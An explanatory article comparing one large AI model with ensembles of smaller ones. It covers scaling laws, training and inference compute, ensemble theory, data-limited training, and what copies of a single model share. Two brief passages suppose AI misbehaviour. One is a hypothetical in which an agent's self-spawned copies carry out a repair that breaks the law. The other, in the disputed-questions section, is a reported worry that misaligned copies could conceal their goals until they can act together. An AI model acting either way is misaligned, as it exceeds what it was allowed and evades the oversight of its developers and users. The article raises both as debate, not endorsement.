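# One large AI model or many smaller ones, and what follows when one model runs as many copies

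## One model, many copies and many models

An AI developer with a fixed budget can train one model as large as the money allows, or train several smaller models and combine their outputs. The choice affects how capable the resulting system is. It also affects what the world's AI systems have in common, because a company can run many copies of one trained model for different customers and tasks, and every copy has the same learned parameters.

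### What training produces

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which are programs that pass data through layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a *parameter* or weight, and training adjusts these numbers to improve the outputs. The number of parameters, N, is the usual measure of a model's size. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than a hundred experts, developers first pre-train a model on an immense body of text and other data, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. They then refine it using smaller, more selective datasets and rewards for good answers, and finally combine it with other software to make a product.

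Engineers save a trained model's parameter values in files called checkpoints, as the *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (2023) explains, and anyone with the checkpoint and enough hardware can run the model. For example, anyone can download Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), a news item on a Chinese technology site, reports that the files take up about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed to half a byte each. That is far more than a home computer can load. But a copy of the files works as well as the original, and making one costs almost nothing compared with training the model.

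A model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. After each token, the model outputs a probability for every token that might come next, and *loss* measures how bad those predictions are. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln p, in units called nats. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 nats, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6. Researchers report the average loss over a large body of text that the model did not see in training.

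Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, since nobody can know for certain how a sentence will continue. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) therefore splits loss into an irreducible part and a reducible part, and only the second can be improved. People don't choose a model for its loss, but researchers rely on loss because it is easy to measure and because, as *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found, it falls smoothly and predictably as developers add parameters, data and computing power.

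### What training and running cost

*Compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model. As a rule of thumb, training a model of N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, and generating one token with the trained model takes about 2N.

The 2 comes from the one multiplication and one addition that each token requires per parameter. Nearly all of a network's computation consists of multiplying incoming numbers by parameters and adding up the results. A finished model needs only one pass through the network, called the forward pass, to produce a token.

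Training also needs a backward pass, to find out how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, represents one layer as C = AB, where A holds the incoming numbers, B the parameters and C the output. The training algorithm needs the derivative of the loss with respect to B to adjust the layer's parameters. It also needs the derivative with respect to A, the previous layer's output, to work out the adjustments to earlier layers. Each derivative takes a matrix multiplication as large as the one in the forward pass, so each adds 2 operations per parameter per token. With the 2 from the forward pass, training takes 6 operations per parameter per token.

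These are approximations that leave out attention, the step that relates each token to the earlier ones and takes more compute as the text gets longer. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, ignored attention because it usually took under 10% of the compute in the models of the time. By the textbook's formula, attention in a model about 8,000 numbers wide uses as much compute as everything else only when the context reaches around 64,000 tokens. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of emissions from training, puts the multiplier between 5 and 8 in practice and takes 6 as its baseline.

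Training a model of 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁴ operations, and generating each token with it takes 2 × 10¹¹. The compute used for training could therefore generate 30 trillion tokens, three times as many as the model was trained on. Because running a model takes so much less compute than training it, a developer with enough compute to train one can usually run a great many copies.

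### Four arrangements

People use the phrase "many AIs" for quite different things, and a good deal of confusion follows.

In the simplest case, a developer runs one model once, for a single conversation or task. A developer can also run one model as many copies. A *copy* is a running instance of a model, with the same parameters as every other copy but its own context. A copy need not have its own machine. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper on where one might locate a mind in such a system, points out that a single chip can process many conversations in parallel, and that successive messages in one conversation may go to different servers.

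An *ensemble* is several separately trained models whose predictions software combines into one. Suppose two members read the same text, and one gives the correct next token a probability of 0.8 while the other gives it 0.2. Their losses are 0.22 and 1.61 nats, an average of 0.92. Averaging the two probabilities gives 0.5, and a loss of 0.69. The gain from combining the models is the difference, 0.22 nats, which Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call the *spread*. Copies of one model cannot produce this gain, because they compute the same probabilities from the same text, and averaging identical predictions changes nothing. Developers do sometimes run one model on a problem many times and take the most common answer. This can help, but the answers vary because tokens are chosen at random, and any error built into the parameters is likely to recur.

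Specialised models each do part of the work, instead of all doing the whole task and pooling their predictions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes ChatGPT as a system that joins several models of different sizes and abilities to a chat interface, web access and other components. A team of copies can look much the same from outside. One instance might write code, another test it and a third draft the documentation, all running from the same file with different instructions.

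| Arrangement | Files of parameters | What each running model works on | Operations per token of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model run once | One | The whole task | 2N |
| One model run as many copies | One | Separate tasks, or parts of one task | 2N |
| Ensemble of S models | S | The same text as every other member | 2N for each member, so 2NS |
| Specialised models | One per speciality | The part of the task that suits it | Twice the size of the model in use |

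Real systems combine copies of one model with other models. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical household in 2030 whose Claude agent starts seventeen copies of itself to repair a slow internet connection. Some of the copies measure the network, others call on a service that runs on a GPT model, a cluster of small Qwen models probes the router, and the family's Alexa coordinates. The repair turns out to have broken the law, and to assign liability, lawyers need to know whether the Claudes are one agent or eighteen. The count is easier when comparing training methods, since the system has eighteen instances with one set of parameters, plus some specialised models from other companies.

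A *mixture-of-experts* model is a single model, though its name suggests a team of specialists too. In an ordinary transformer, the standard design for language models, every token passes through the same large block of parameters in each layer. A mixture-of-experts layer has many such blocks, called "experts". A small gating network picks a few of them for each token, and the layer adds up their outputs. Kimi, the Moonshot team behind Kimi K3, reported in July 2026 that the model uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time. K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, uses about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, or just under 4%.

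One training run adjusts all the experts and the gate together to reduce one loss, and it produces one checkpoint. No expert could write a sentence by itself, since its output is only an intermediate quantity for the next layer. The gate makes a fresh selection of experts for each token, so only some of the model's parameters are active at a time. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) follows the usual convention of counting only active parameters as N in the 6ND rule. K3.1 Pro therefore takes about as many operations per token as an ordinary model with 104 billion parameters, but whoever runs it must still store all 2.8 trillion.

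### What copies share and what they do not

A model's parameters determine the probabilities it computes for any given text. Copies therefore share the factual knowledge, style, readiness to refuse a request, and blind spots that the model acquired in training. If one copy reliably gets a trick question wrong, the others will tend to get it wrong too.

Each copy of a model has its own context, meaning the text in front of it. Copies may also have different instructions, which the business or user supplies, different memory, such as notes from earlier sessions, and different tools, such as a web browser or access to a bank account. During a conversation, the context grows but the parameters don't change. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) uses a much stricter notion of sameness in one of its tests, where an "identical deployment" has the same parameters, context, objective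 and preferences as another. Ordinary copies have the same parameters but usually differ in context, and whether they have the same objective is disputed.

Two copies can diverge even from the same starting text, because the software picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) measured this effect. In one example, the researchers asked a model to reason about how likely a player in the party game Werewolf was to be the werewolf. They sampled five separate lines of reasoning for a case and then asked for probabilities. Answers that followed the same reasoning were closer to each other than answers that followed different reasoning. But an observer who had seen only one line of reasoning could usually predict the answers that followed another with some success. This suggests that much of the model's opinion came from the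 shared parameters, though a few paragraphs of text could shift it.

### Between a copy and a separate model

*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data, to suit it to a task or a way of behaving. It produces a new checkpoint, so a fine-tuned variant is strictly a different model from its parent, but it starts from the parent's parameters and usually ends near them. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) showed that researchers can work out which model descends from which by finding the smallest distances between their parameters. In *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026), a study of methods for merging models, one round of fine-tuning moved the parameters by 6.34, about 0.4% of their overall size of 1,427. Only 7% of the parameters in the middle layer that the study sampled kept exactly their old value.

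Distance in parameters is a crude guide to behaviour, since even instruction tuning, which turns a program that continues text into one that does what the user asks, is a form of fine-tuning. Comparing predictions is a better test. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues did this with small language models that shared the first part of their training, then went through the remaining data in different orders. By their fitted curve, models that split halfway through training have about 63% less spread in their predictions than fully separate models, and models that split with a tenth of the run to go have about 82% less. They also tried LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by leaving the original parameters unchanged and training a small add-on. Pairs of LoRA variants had between a quarter and a half of the spread of ordinary branches from the same checkpoint.

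On that evidence, fine-tuned variants are much closer to copies than to separate models. But the branches in this experiment all went on learning the same thing from the same data, whereas companies fine-tune models to make them do different things. Moonshot, for example, made K3.1 Pro from K3 largely by further training across hundreds of fields. Models can also behave alike without having any parameters in common. This can happen through distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a "teacher". So it makes little sense to call a set of AI systems homogeneous without saying whether they are alike in their parameters, training method or goals.

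### The questions in dispute

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that training a very large model is the best use of a fixed amount of compute, but they compared single models only with one another, not with ensembles. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues argue that beyond some size, an ensemble should outperform a single larger model for the same budget, because the gain from combining models shrinks more slowly than the gain from enlarging one. However, most of the ensembles they measured still performed worse than the larger model.

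Knowing whether to train one large model or many smaller ones does not fully settle what follows if most AI systems are copies of a few models. A developer with a good five-member ensemble would presumably run many copies of it.

Some people worry that a population of copies will be safe or *misaligned* (pursuing goals that its developers and users did not intend) more or less as a whole. Misaligned copies could hold back until they were able to act together, so there might be no small early failure to serve as a warning. Some people who expect this also see a benefit in it, since AIs with the same goals have less to fight over. Sceptics answer that identical parameters do not guarantee identical goals, because copies serve different users under different instructions, and that humans are also built very much alike yet often fail to cooperate. It is also unclear how much using separately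 trained models would help. They may fail on different cases and so catch each other's mistakes, or they may fail together because they learned from such similar data by such similar methods.

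## The case for training one model as large as the budget allows

If a developer splits a training budget among several models, each will be worse than a single model trained with the whole budget. Splitting helps only if combining the models' predictions more than makes up for that difference. The size of the difference depends on how fast loss falls as parameters and training text increase.

### How large is large?

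Kaplan and colleagues gave the first large-scale answer in 2020. They trained language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that, given plenty of text, loss fell in proportion to N^−0.076, where N is the number of parameters. Doubling a model's size therefore cut its loss by about 5%. Larger models also needed fewer tokens to reach a given loss. They concluded that developers should spend most of any extra compute, C, on size, with N growing as C^0.73 and the amount of training data, D, only as C^0.27, and should stop training long before the model stops improving.

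Developers followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on the same number of tokens, while Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and was trained on slightly fewer tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) argued in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that these models were much too large for the compute used to train them. The team trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters. In one set of experiments, they fixed the compute at nine levels and trained models of various sizes at each. The smallest models did badly because they had too few parameters, and the largest because the compute ran out before they had been trained on enough text. The best size lay in between. As compute (C) rose, the best size grew as C^0.49 and the best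 number of training tokens as C^0.51, so a developer who doubles one should double the other. Two other ways of analysing the runs gave exponents for size of 0.50 and 0.46. At the scale of Gopher, the recommended ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter.

To test this, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with a quarter of Gopher's parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%, and did better in 51 of the subjects. The team acknowledged that they had compared only one pair of large models. But *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, lists other groups that also found model size and training data should grow at roughly the same rate. One of those groups found that developers with better text need fewer tokens per parameter.

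Part of the disagreement with the 2020 result comes from how the two teams trained their models. The training algorithm makes smaller and smaller adjustments as a run goes on, and a model does best when this schedule matches the length of its run. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for every model, so their figures for short runs came from partway through long ones and were worse than short runs with a matching schedule would have given. Hoffmann and colleagues think this contributed to the 2020 result favouring larger models.

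The 2020 team also left out the parameters that link tokens to the numbers inside the network, which make up most of a very small model. A table in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) shows that the 2020 method counts a model of 5.2 million parameters as 0.33 million, and one of 902 million as 826 million. The larger model is really 174 times the size of the smaller one, but about 2,500 times its size by the 2020 count. Anyone fitting a curve to the 2020 counts would tend to overstate how fast model size should grow as the budget grows.

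In 2022, Chinchilla outperformed a model four times its size that had been trained with the same amount of compute. The result changed the recommended balance between model size and training data for a single model. It did not test whether to divide the compute among several models, so it is not evidence for doing so.

### What splitting the budget costs

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts loss from size and data together:

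L = E + aN^−α + bD^−β

E is the irreducible loss. The second term is the loss added by having only N parameters, since a small network cannot represent every pattern in language however long it trains. The third is the loss added by training on only D tokens. The second term shrinks as N grows and the third as D grows, both more and more slowly.

The 2022 values were E = 1.69, a = 406.4, b = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Other researchers have since refitted them, and they depend on the text and how it is split into tokens, so the figures below are illustrative. For a model of Chinchilla's size and data, the size term is 0.0835 nats and the data term is 0.1632, so the predicted loss is about 1.937.

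The same compute would train four models of 35 billion parameters on 0.7 trillion tokens each, since halving both numbers quarters the compute each model needs. The size term rises to 0.1057 and the data term to 0.1981, so each model has a predicted loss of about 1.994. To beat the single model, combining the four must lower the loss by more than 0.057 nats, which is almost a fifth of each model's reducible loss and as much as one of them would gain from four times the compute. If the budget is split in the same way between two models, the required gain is 0.027 nats, and among sixteen it is 0.128.

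The developer could also divide the budget among four models of 17.5 billion parameters, each trained on the full 1.4 trillion tokens, which takes the same compute and gives slightly lower losses. But the single model could also be made smaller and trained on more tokens. Under this formula, Chinchilla was too large. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated a best size of 40 billion parameters for Gopher's budget, and the rounded values above put it closer to 32 billion.

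| What the budget buys | Tokens per model | Predicted loss of each model | Operations per token of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model of 70 billion parameters | 1.4 trillion | 1.937 | 1.4 × 10¹¹ |
| Four models of 35 billion | 0.7 trillion | 1.994 | 2.8 × 10¹¹ in total |
| Four models of 17.5 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.987 | 1.4 × 10¹¹ in total |
| One model of 32 billion | 3 trillion | 1.931 | 6.4 × 10¹⁰ |

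With well-chosen sizes for both the single model and the ensemble's members, the ensemble has to gain about 0.056 nats, almost the same as in the first comparison. So the required gain does not come from a poor choice of sizes.

The formula predicts the loss of one model at a time, so it cannot be used to determine whether real ensembles meet this threshold. Most of the ensembles that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured did not. The formula also assumes that every token is new. If a developer has run out of new text, the comparison is more favourable to ensembles.

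### A theorem about splitting

*No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles* (Ruben, Tong and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for one simplified kind of model, splitting a large model into several smaller ones never helps.

A *random-feature* model uses randomly chosen formulas to turn each input into a list of numbers, called features. A typical formula takes a random weighted sum of the input and passes it through a simple nonlinear function. Training keeps these formulas fixed and adjusts only how much weight each feature gets in the final prediction, fitting the training examples while penalising large weights. The penalty, a form of *regularisation*, keeps the model from fitting noise, and the developer chooses its strength, λ.

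A developer can divide a fixed total of M features equally among K models, train them all on the same examples, and average their predictions. Ruben and colleagues proved that, if the developer picks the best λ in each case, the expected error is lowest when K = 1 and rises with every further split. The only exception is a task with nothing to learn, where splitting makes no difference.

The reason lies in two sources of error. *Bias* is the error that would remain after averaging over every possible random choice of features. *Variance* is the extra error that comes from the particular features a model happened to get. For an ensemble of K models,

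error = bias² + variance/K

Averaging K models divides the variance by K and leaves the bias unchanged. A developer can instead make one model K times larger and adjust λ so that its bias stays the same. Ruben and colleagues showed that this reduces the variance by more than a factor of K. The larger model therefore has the same bias as the ensemble and less variance, and retuning λ can only improve it further.

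The theorem is stated in terms of features, not compute, but for language models the two correspond fairly closely. Training K models of N/K parameters each on the same D tokens takes K × 6(N/K)D = 6ND operations, the same as training one model of N parameters. The four models of 17.5 billion parameters in the table are a split of this kind.

The proof assumes that all ensemble members learn the same task from the same data and that the error is squared error. It also uses an approximation that becomes accurate as the numbers of features and examples grow. The most important condition is that the developer tunes λ, because a single model with a badly chosen λ can overfit and lose to an ensemble. In the experiments, ensembles came close to the best possible error over a wider range of λ than single models did, so they are a reasonable choice for someone who cannot tune carefully.

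In *No Free Lunch from Random Feature Ensembles*, Ruben and colleagues tested how splitting 1,024 features among several smaller models affects performance on image tasks. They used CIFAR-10 photographs sorted into two groups and handwritten digits from MNIST. Splitting barely hurt performance as long as each smaller model still had many more features than there were training examples, but it did considerably more harm once the examples outnumbered the features. The paper's plain-language summary puts modern language models in the second situation because they learn from such vast amounts of text.

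Even there, an ensemble can nearly match a single large model if its members grow fast enough and the task is easy enough, meaning that the answer depends mostly on the broad patterns that the features capture best. Neither image task was that easy. By the values that Ruben and colleagues fitted for the photographs, quadrupling the number of features cuts the error by about 13% if they all go into larger models, but by about 7% if the developer doubles both the size and the number of models.

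The theorem is harder to apply to large neural networks, which learn their own features. In the limiting case where a network's features barely change during training, the network behaves like the models in the theorem. Ruben and colleagues infer that if ensembles of tuned deep networks ever beat a single network of the same total size, feature learning must be responsible. In earlier experiments that they cite, adding networks to an ensemble usually helped much less than making one network larger, but in some cases the larger network was not better. They also left out ensembles whose members specialise in different parts of a task, which they think might do better than a single large network. I would not use the theorem to predict how language models will behave, but it does put the burden of proof on anyone who expects averaging several models to help more than making one model larger.

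People also use ensembles to detect uncertainty, since disagreement among the members suggests that the answer is uncertain. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022), Abe and colleagues argued that a larger single network can match an ensemble at this too. If so, an ensemble should be compared with a larger network that uses the same resources, because comparing it with one of its own members overstates its advantage.

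### Running costs and breadth

An ensemble runs all its members for every token, so the four models of 17.5 billion parameters in the table together take about twice as many operations per token as the best single model. In general, if size and data grow together, each of K members has about 1/√K of the single model's parameters, so running all of them takes about √K times as many operations per token. The developer also needs memory for every member and has to refine and test each one after pre-training.

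Running costs also count against very large single models. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) describes how developers who expect heavy use train smaller models on more tokens than the Chinchilla rule recommends. They pay more for training to get a model that is cheaper to run.

Under the 2022 formula, a model of 16 billion parameters would need about 7.3 trillion training tokens to match the predicted loss of the 32-billion model in the table. Training it would take about 21% more compute, but it would save 3.2 × 10¹⁰ operations on every token it processed in use. After about 3.8 trillion tokens of use, the smaller model would have used less compute in total. This estimate applies the formula well beyond the 20 tokens per parameter at which Chinchilla was trained, so the exact break-even point is uncertain.

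"As large as the budget allows" is therefore bad advice for a popular model if the budget covers only training. A smaller single model is a better remedy than an ensemble, because heavy use increases the extra cost of running an ensemble.

Breadth is another reason to train one model. Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on books, Wikipedia and other text unlike the training data. Loss on this text was higher by a roughly constant amount, but it fell in step with loss on text like the training data. This shows that general improvement carries over to new material, but not that learning to program, for example, helps a model with law.

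Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, claims more broadly in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the many techniques behind modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training one predictor on a very large body of data. If that is right, a developer who trains five specialists from scratch pays for much of the same general learning five times. The argument is weaker against an ensemble of generalists, because each member can learn from every field.

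Ensembles do have a practical advantage, because their members can train at the same time without exchanging information, whereas the chips training one large model have to keep sharing results. Ruben and colleagues expect ensembles to remain attractive for this reason, even where a single model would be somewhat more accurate.

### What leading laboratories do in 2026

Laboratories usually keep their training compute secret, but in December 2026 Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) notes that the total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards good answers. For comparison, Hoffmann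 and colleagues estimated that a model with a trillion parameters should be trained with 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations.

Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more, so they could be exceptions to "most." Nesov also lowered an earlier guess of 650 billion active parameters for the Opus 4 models to about 450 billion.

Jared Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has contributed more than compute to the growth in capabilities in recent years. He adds that compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research. An outside estimate, in *My picture of the present in AI*, is that algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress. Finding better algorithms also takes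 compute, because researchers have to run experiments, so a laboratory that spent its whole budget on one training run would have nothing left for them.

Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) examined 13 OpenAI models tested on a fixed sample from the company's own codebase. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The figures don't show why, and larger models, better data and better algorithms could all have contributed. Anthropic's loss is still falling too. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that an unreleased model from November has a much lower loss than its predecessors.

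Many algorithmic improvements help more at larger scale, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* In an example with invented numbers, switching to a mixture-of-experts design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. Where that pattern holds, a developer who splits one large run into several small ones loses part of the algorithmic gain as well as the size. Improvements that help equally at every scale do not favour one model over several, since a developer can use them to train every member of an ensemble.

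## The case for training several models and combining them

With an unlimited supply of new text, four smaller models would have to gain an estimated 0.06 nats from being combined to match one large model trained with the same compute. Ensembles do much better when developers have to train on the same text repeatedly, and researchers have begun to measure how much better.

### Why averaging helps

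Two models trained on the same text by the same method make some of the same mistakes, because neither learns what the text leaves out. But they start from different random parameters and may process the text in a different order, so each also makes mistakes of its own. Averaging their predictions partly cancels these individual mistakes but leaves the shared ones.

For squared error, the size of the effect follows from simple algebra. Let C_self be the average squared error of one member, and C_cross the average product of two different members' errors on the same input. Squaring the sum of K errors gives K² products. K of them pair a member with itself, and K(K − 1) pair two different members. Dividing by K² gives the error of the average:

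error = C_cross + (C_self − C_cross)/K

*A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (Yang, Miao and Bordelon, 2026) uses this formula to study ensembles. C_cross is the shared part of the error, which averaging cannot remove, and C_self − C_cross is the individual part, which averaging over K members divides by K. The random-feature theorem in the previous section relies on the same split. If a single model has an error of 1.0, of which 0.6 is shared, averaging two members lowers the error to 0.8, which is half the reduction that averaging can achieve. Four members lower it to 0.7, and no number of members can lower it below 0.6.

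Language models are scored by loss instead of squared error, but a similar rule applies. Yang, Miao and Bordelon trained 20 small models on the same text and found that the part of the loss that averaging could remove shrank roughly as 1/K.

There is also an exact result for loss, if the ensemble averages the logarithms of its members' probabilities. For each possible next token, take the geometric mean of the probabilities that the members gave it. These means add up to a number Z, which is at most 1, so the software divides them all by Z to get proper probabilities. It follows that

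average loss of the members − loss of the ensemble = −ln Z

The left-hand side is the spread, so the gain over the average member depends only on how much the members disagree. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and one model gives the first a probability of 0.9 while the other gives it 0.5. The geometric means are 0.67 and 0.22, so Z is 0.894 and the ensemble's probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. If the first token comes next, the members' average loss is 0.40 nats and the ensemble's is 0.29. If the second comes next, the losses are 1.50 and 1.39. The gain is 0.11 nats in both cases, so a developer can measure it without knowing which token comes next.

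An ensemble of this kind is therefore never worse than its average member, though it can be worse than its best one. If two models have losses of 2.0 and 2.3 nats, their average is 2.15, so combining them beats using the better model alone only if the spread exceeds 0.15 nats. This matters mainly when someone combines finished models of very different quality, rather than when a developer trains several equally good ones.

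### When the text runs out

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how best to train with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute. They expect developers to face this problem because, by the estimates they cite, the text on the web grows by about 3% each year while the compute used for pre-training grows fourfold. To simulate this on a small scale, they trained models of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens of web text, going over the text many times.

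The standard method soon stopped working. After too many passes, a model *overfits*, meaning it keeps getting better at predicting its training text but gets worse at predicting new text. Larger models also overfit, and the one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 600 million. Kim and colleagues fixed this with much stronger *weight decay*, a form of regularisation that pulls the parameters towards zero. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. Loss then fell steadily with size, along a curve that levels off at 3.43 nats.

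They then kept the size fixed at 300 million parameters and increased the number of models. This curve levels off lower.

| Method, with 200 million tokens of text | Loss in nats |
|---|---|
| One model, standard weight decay | 3.75 (best size tested) |
| One model of unlimited size, tuned weight decay | 3.43 |
| Unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models, each tuned to work alone | 3.34 |
| The same, tuned to work as an ensemble | 3.27 |
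| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size | 3.17 |

Combining three 300-million-parameter models was enough to get below a loss of 3.43, the limit for a single model of any size. But ensembles of 150-million-parameter models level off above 3.43, so a developer can't make up for very weak models by adding more of them.

Kim and colleagues lowered the ensemble's loss from 3.34 to 3.27 by making each member worse on its own. They doubled the number of passes over the text and halved the weight decay, so that every member overfitted. A 300-million-parameter model tuned to work alone had a loss of 3.57, while one tuned for an ensemble had a loss of 3.71. Combining eight of the models tuned for an ensemble brought the loss down to 3.32. That is a drop of 0.39 nats, which outweighs the 0.14 by which each model was worse alone. Models that overfit in different ways disagree more, and averaging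 their outputs removes much of the error that overfitting adds.

The team estimates that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to reach the 3.17 in the last row. That figure depends on extending fitted curves to infinitely many infinitely large models, and Kim and colleagues advise readers to treat these limits as rough estimates. The best ensemble they actually trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, matched what the standard method would achieve with 3.75 times as much text. For a single well-regularised model of that size, the figure was 2.09 times, so regularisation accounts for a good part of the saving. The team repeated the work with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found similar savings.

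The gains also showed up in a more practical test. Kim and colleagues took Llama 3.2 3B, an existing model from Meta, and trained it further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, going over them four times. One model trained this way averaged 35.8% on three mathematics tests, two combined averaged 38.8%, and eight combined averaged 40.6%. A single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens from the same source averaged 39.2%.

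All this is compatible with the case for one large model, which is about getting the most from limited compute when there is enough new text. Kim and colleagues treated compute as unlimited. Their results show that when text is scarce, a larger model soon runs out of things to learn from it, but combining it with a second model trained on the same text can still improve performance.

### Why the members have to train separately

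Kim and colleagues explain the benefit with a theory by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li. A model can often make a correct prediction from any one of several clues. For example, it can recognize a car in a photograph by its wheels, windows or headlights. Once a model has learned enough clues to get its training examples right, further training does little to teach it the rest. Another model with a different random start may learn different clues, and together they cover more of them.

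If this is right, the models must learn independently. When Kim and colleagues trained ten models jointly, adjusting them all to reduce the loss of their combined prediction, that loss was only 0.02 nats lower than a single model's. They suspect that mixture-of-experts models, whose experts also train together, would gain little for the same reason, but they did not settle this by experiment.

Small changes in training are enough to make the members different. Changing only the random starting parameters or only the order of the text gave most of the benefit, and changing the order worked slightly better. The resulting models had almost the same loss, with a standard deviation of less than 0.01 nats, but their predictions for individual tokens differed enough to make combining them worthwhile.

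In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) needed fewer separate training runs because they took many ensemble members from each one. They trained two models of 1.8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens, saved each model every two passes through the data, and built an ensemble from the best of the 128 saved versions. Under the rules of the public challenge they entered, this was equivalent to training on about 12 times as much text. Raising the total number of passes from 256 to 960 increased that only to 12.9 times. Versions saved from one run share much of their training history, so this method falls between training one model and training many.

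### Turning an ensemble back into one model

To avoid running a whole ensemble, Kim and colleagues distilled eight 300-million-parameter models, 2.4 billion parameters in all, into one new student model with 300 million parameters. They had the eight models generate a large amount of text, mixed it with the original 200 million tokens, and trained the student on the mixture.

The student's loss was 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best ordinary model of its size and 3.32 for the teacher ensemble. It kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage and took an eighth as much compute to run. Its loss was also below 3.43, the limit for a single model of any size trained in the ordinary way.

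The ensemble accounts for only part of the improvement. The team also tried a single 300-million-parameter model as the teacher, with a student of the same size, and that student reached 3.43. So about two thirds of the improvement from 3.57 to 3.36 was possible without an ensemble. Mixing in the original text was essential, because a student trained only on the teacher's writing did much worse than the teacher. The comparison between the two teachers is not quite equal, because the ensemble's student trained on about two and a half times as many tokens as the single model's student.

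*Model soups* average the members' parameters instead of their predictions, which takes less compute than other ways of getting a single model. When the members were trained from scratch, the averaged model did little better than guessing. Averaging worked for the Llama models in the mathematics test, which had all started from the same parameters. The average of eight models scored 41.3%, slightly more than the ensemble of the same eight.

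Distillation makes ensembles more attractive to developers, but it also means a company can train several models without making the AI systems in use more varied. A company could train eight models, distil them into one, and run a million copies of it. Users would get most of the ensemble's accuracy, but every copy would have the same parameters, so the disagreements that made the ensemble more accurate would be gone.

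### How averaging delays overfitting

Yang, Miao and Bordelon compared ensembles and single models at equal training budgets, which Kim and colleagues had not set out to do. They trained models on 100 million tokens of web text for 40 passes. An ensemble of four 85-million-parameter models had a loss 0.16 nats lower than a single model with twice the width and four times the parameters of each member. Across six member sizes, from 11 million to 170 million parameters, four-member ensembles beat wider or deeper single models by 0.12 to 0.20 nats. These gains are two to four times what an ensemble would need under the 2022 scaling formula, though the formula describes training on new text.

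When a model trains repeatedly on the same text, it at first mostly learns patterns that also hold in new text. Later it learns more and more coincidences in that text, and which ones it learns depends partly on its random start. In these experiments, an 85-million-parameter model performed best after 9 to 14 passes, depending on the amount of text, and then got worse.

In the simplified model that Yang, Miao and Bordelon analysed mathematically, the individual part of the error keeps growing with the square root of training time, while the shared part stays bounded. A single model should stop training when the growth of the individual part starts to outweigh what the model is still learning. An ensemble of K models divides the individual part by K, so its members can usefully train for longer. The language models behaved similarly. The individual part of their loss grew about tenfold between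 the first thousand training steps and the fortieth pass. According to the fitted curve, the best stopping point for an ensemble of four is about 45% later than for a single model.

A single larger model has no such remedy, and it gains little from its size when text is so scarce. According to the team's fit, quadrupling the size of a 170-million-parameter model lowers its loss by only about 0.09 nats.

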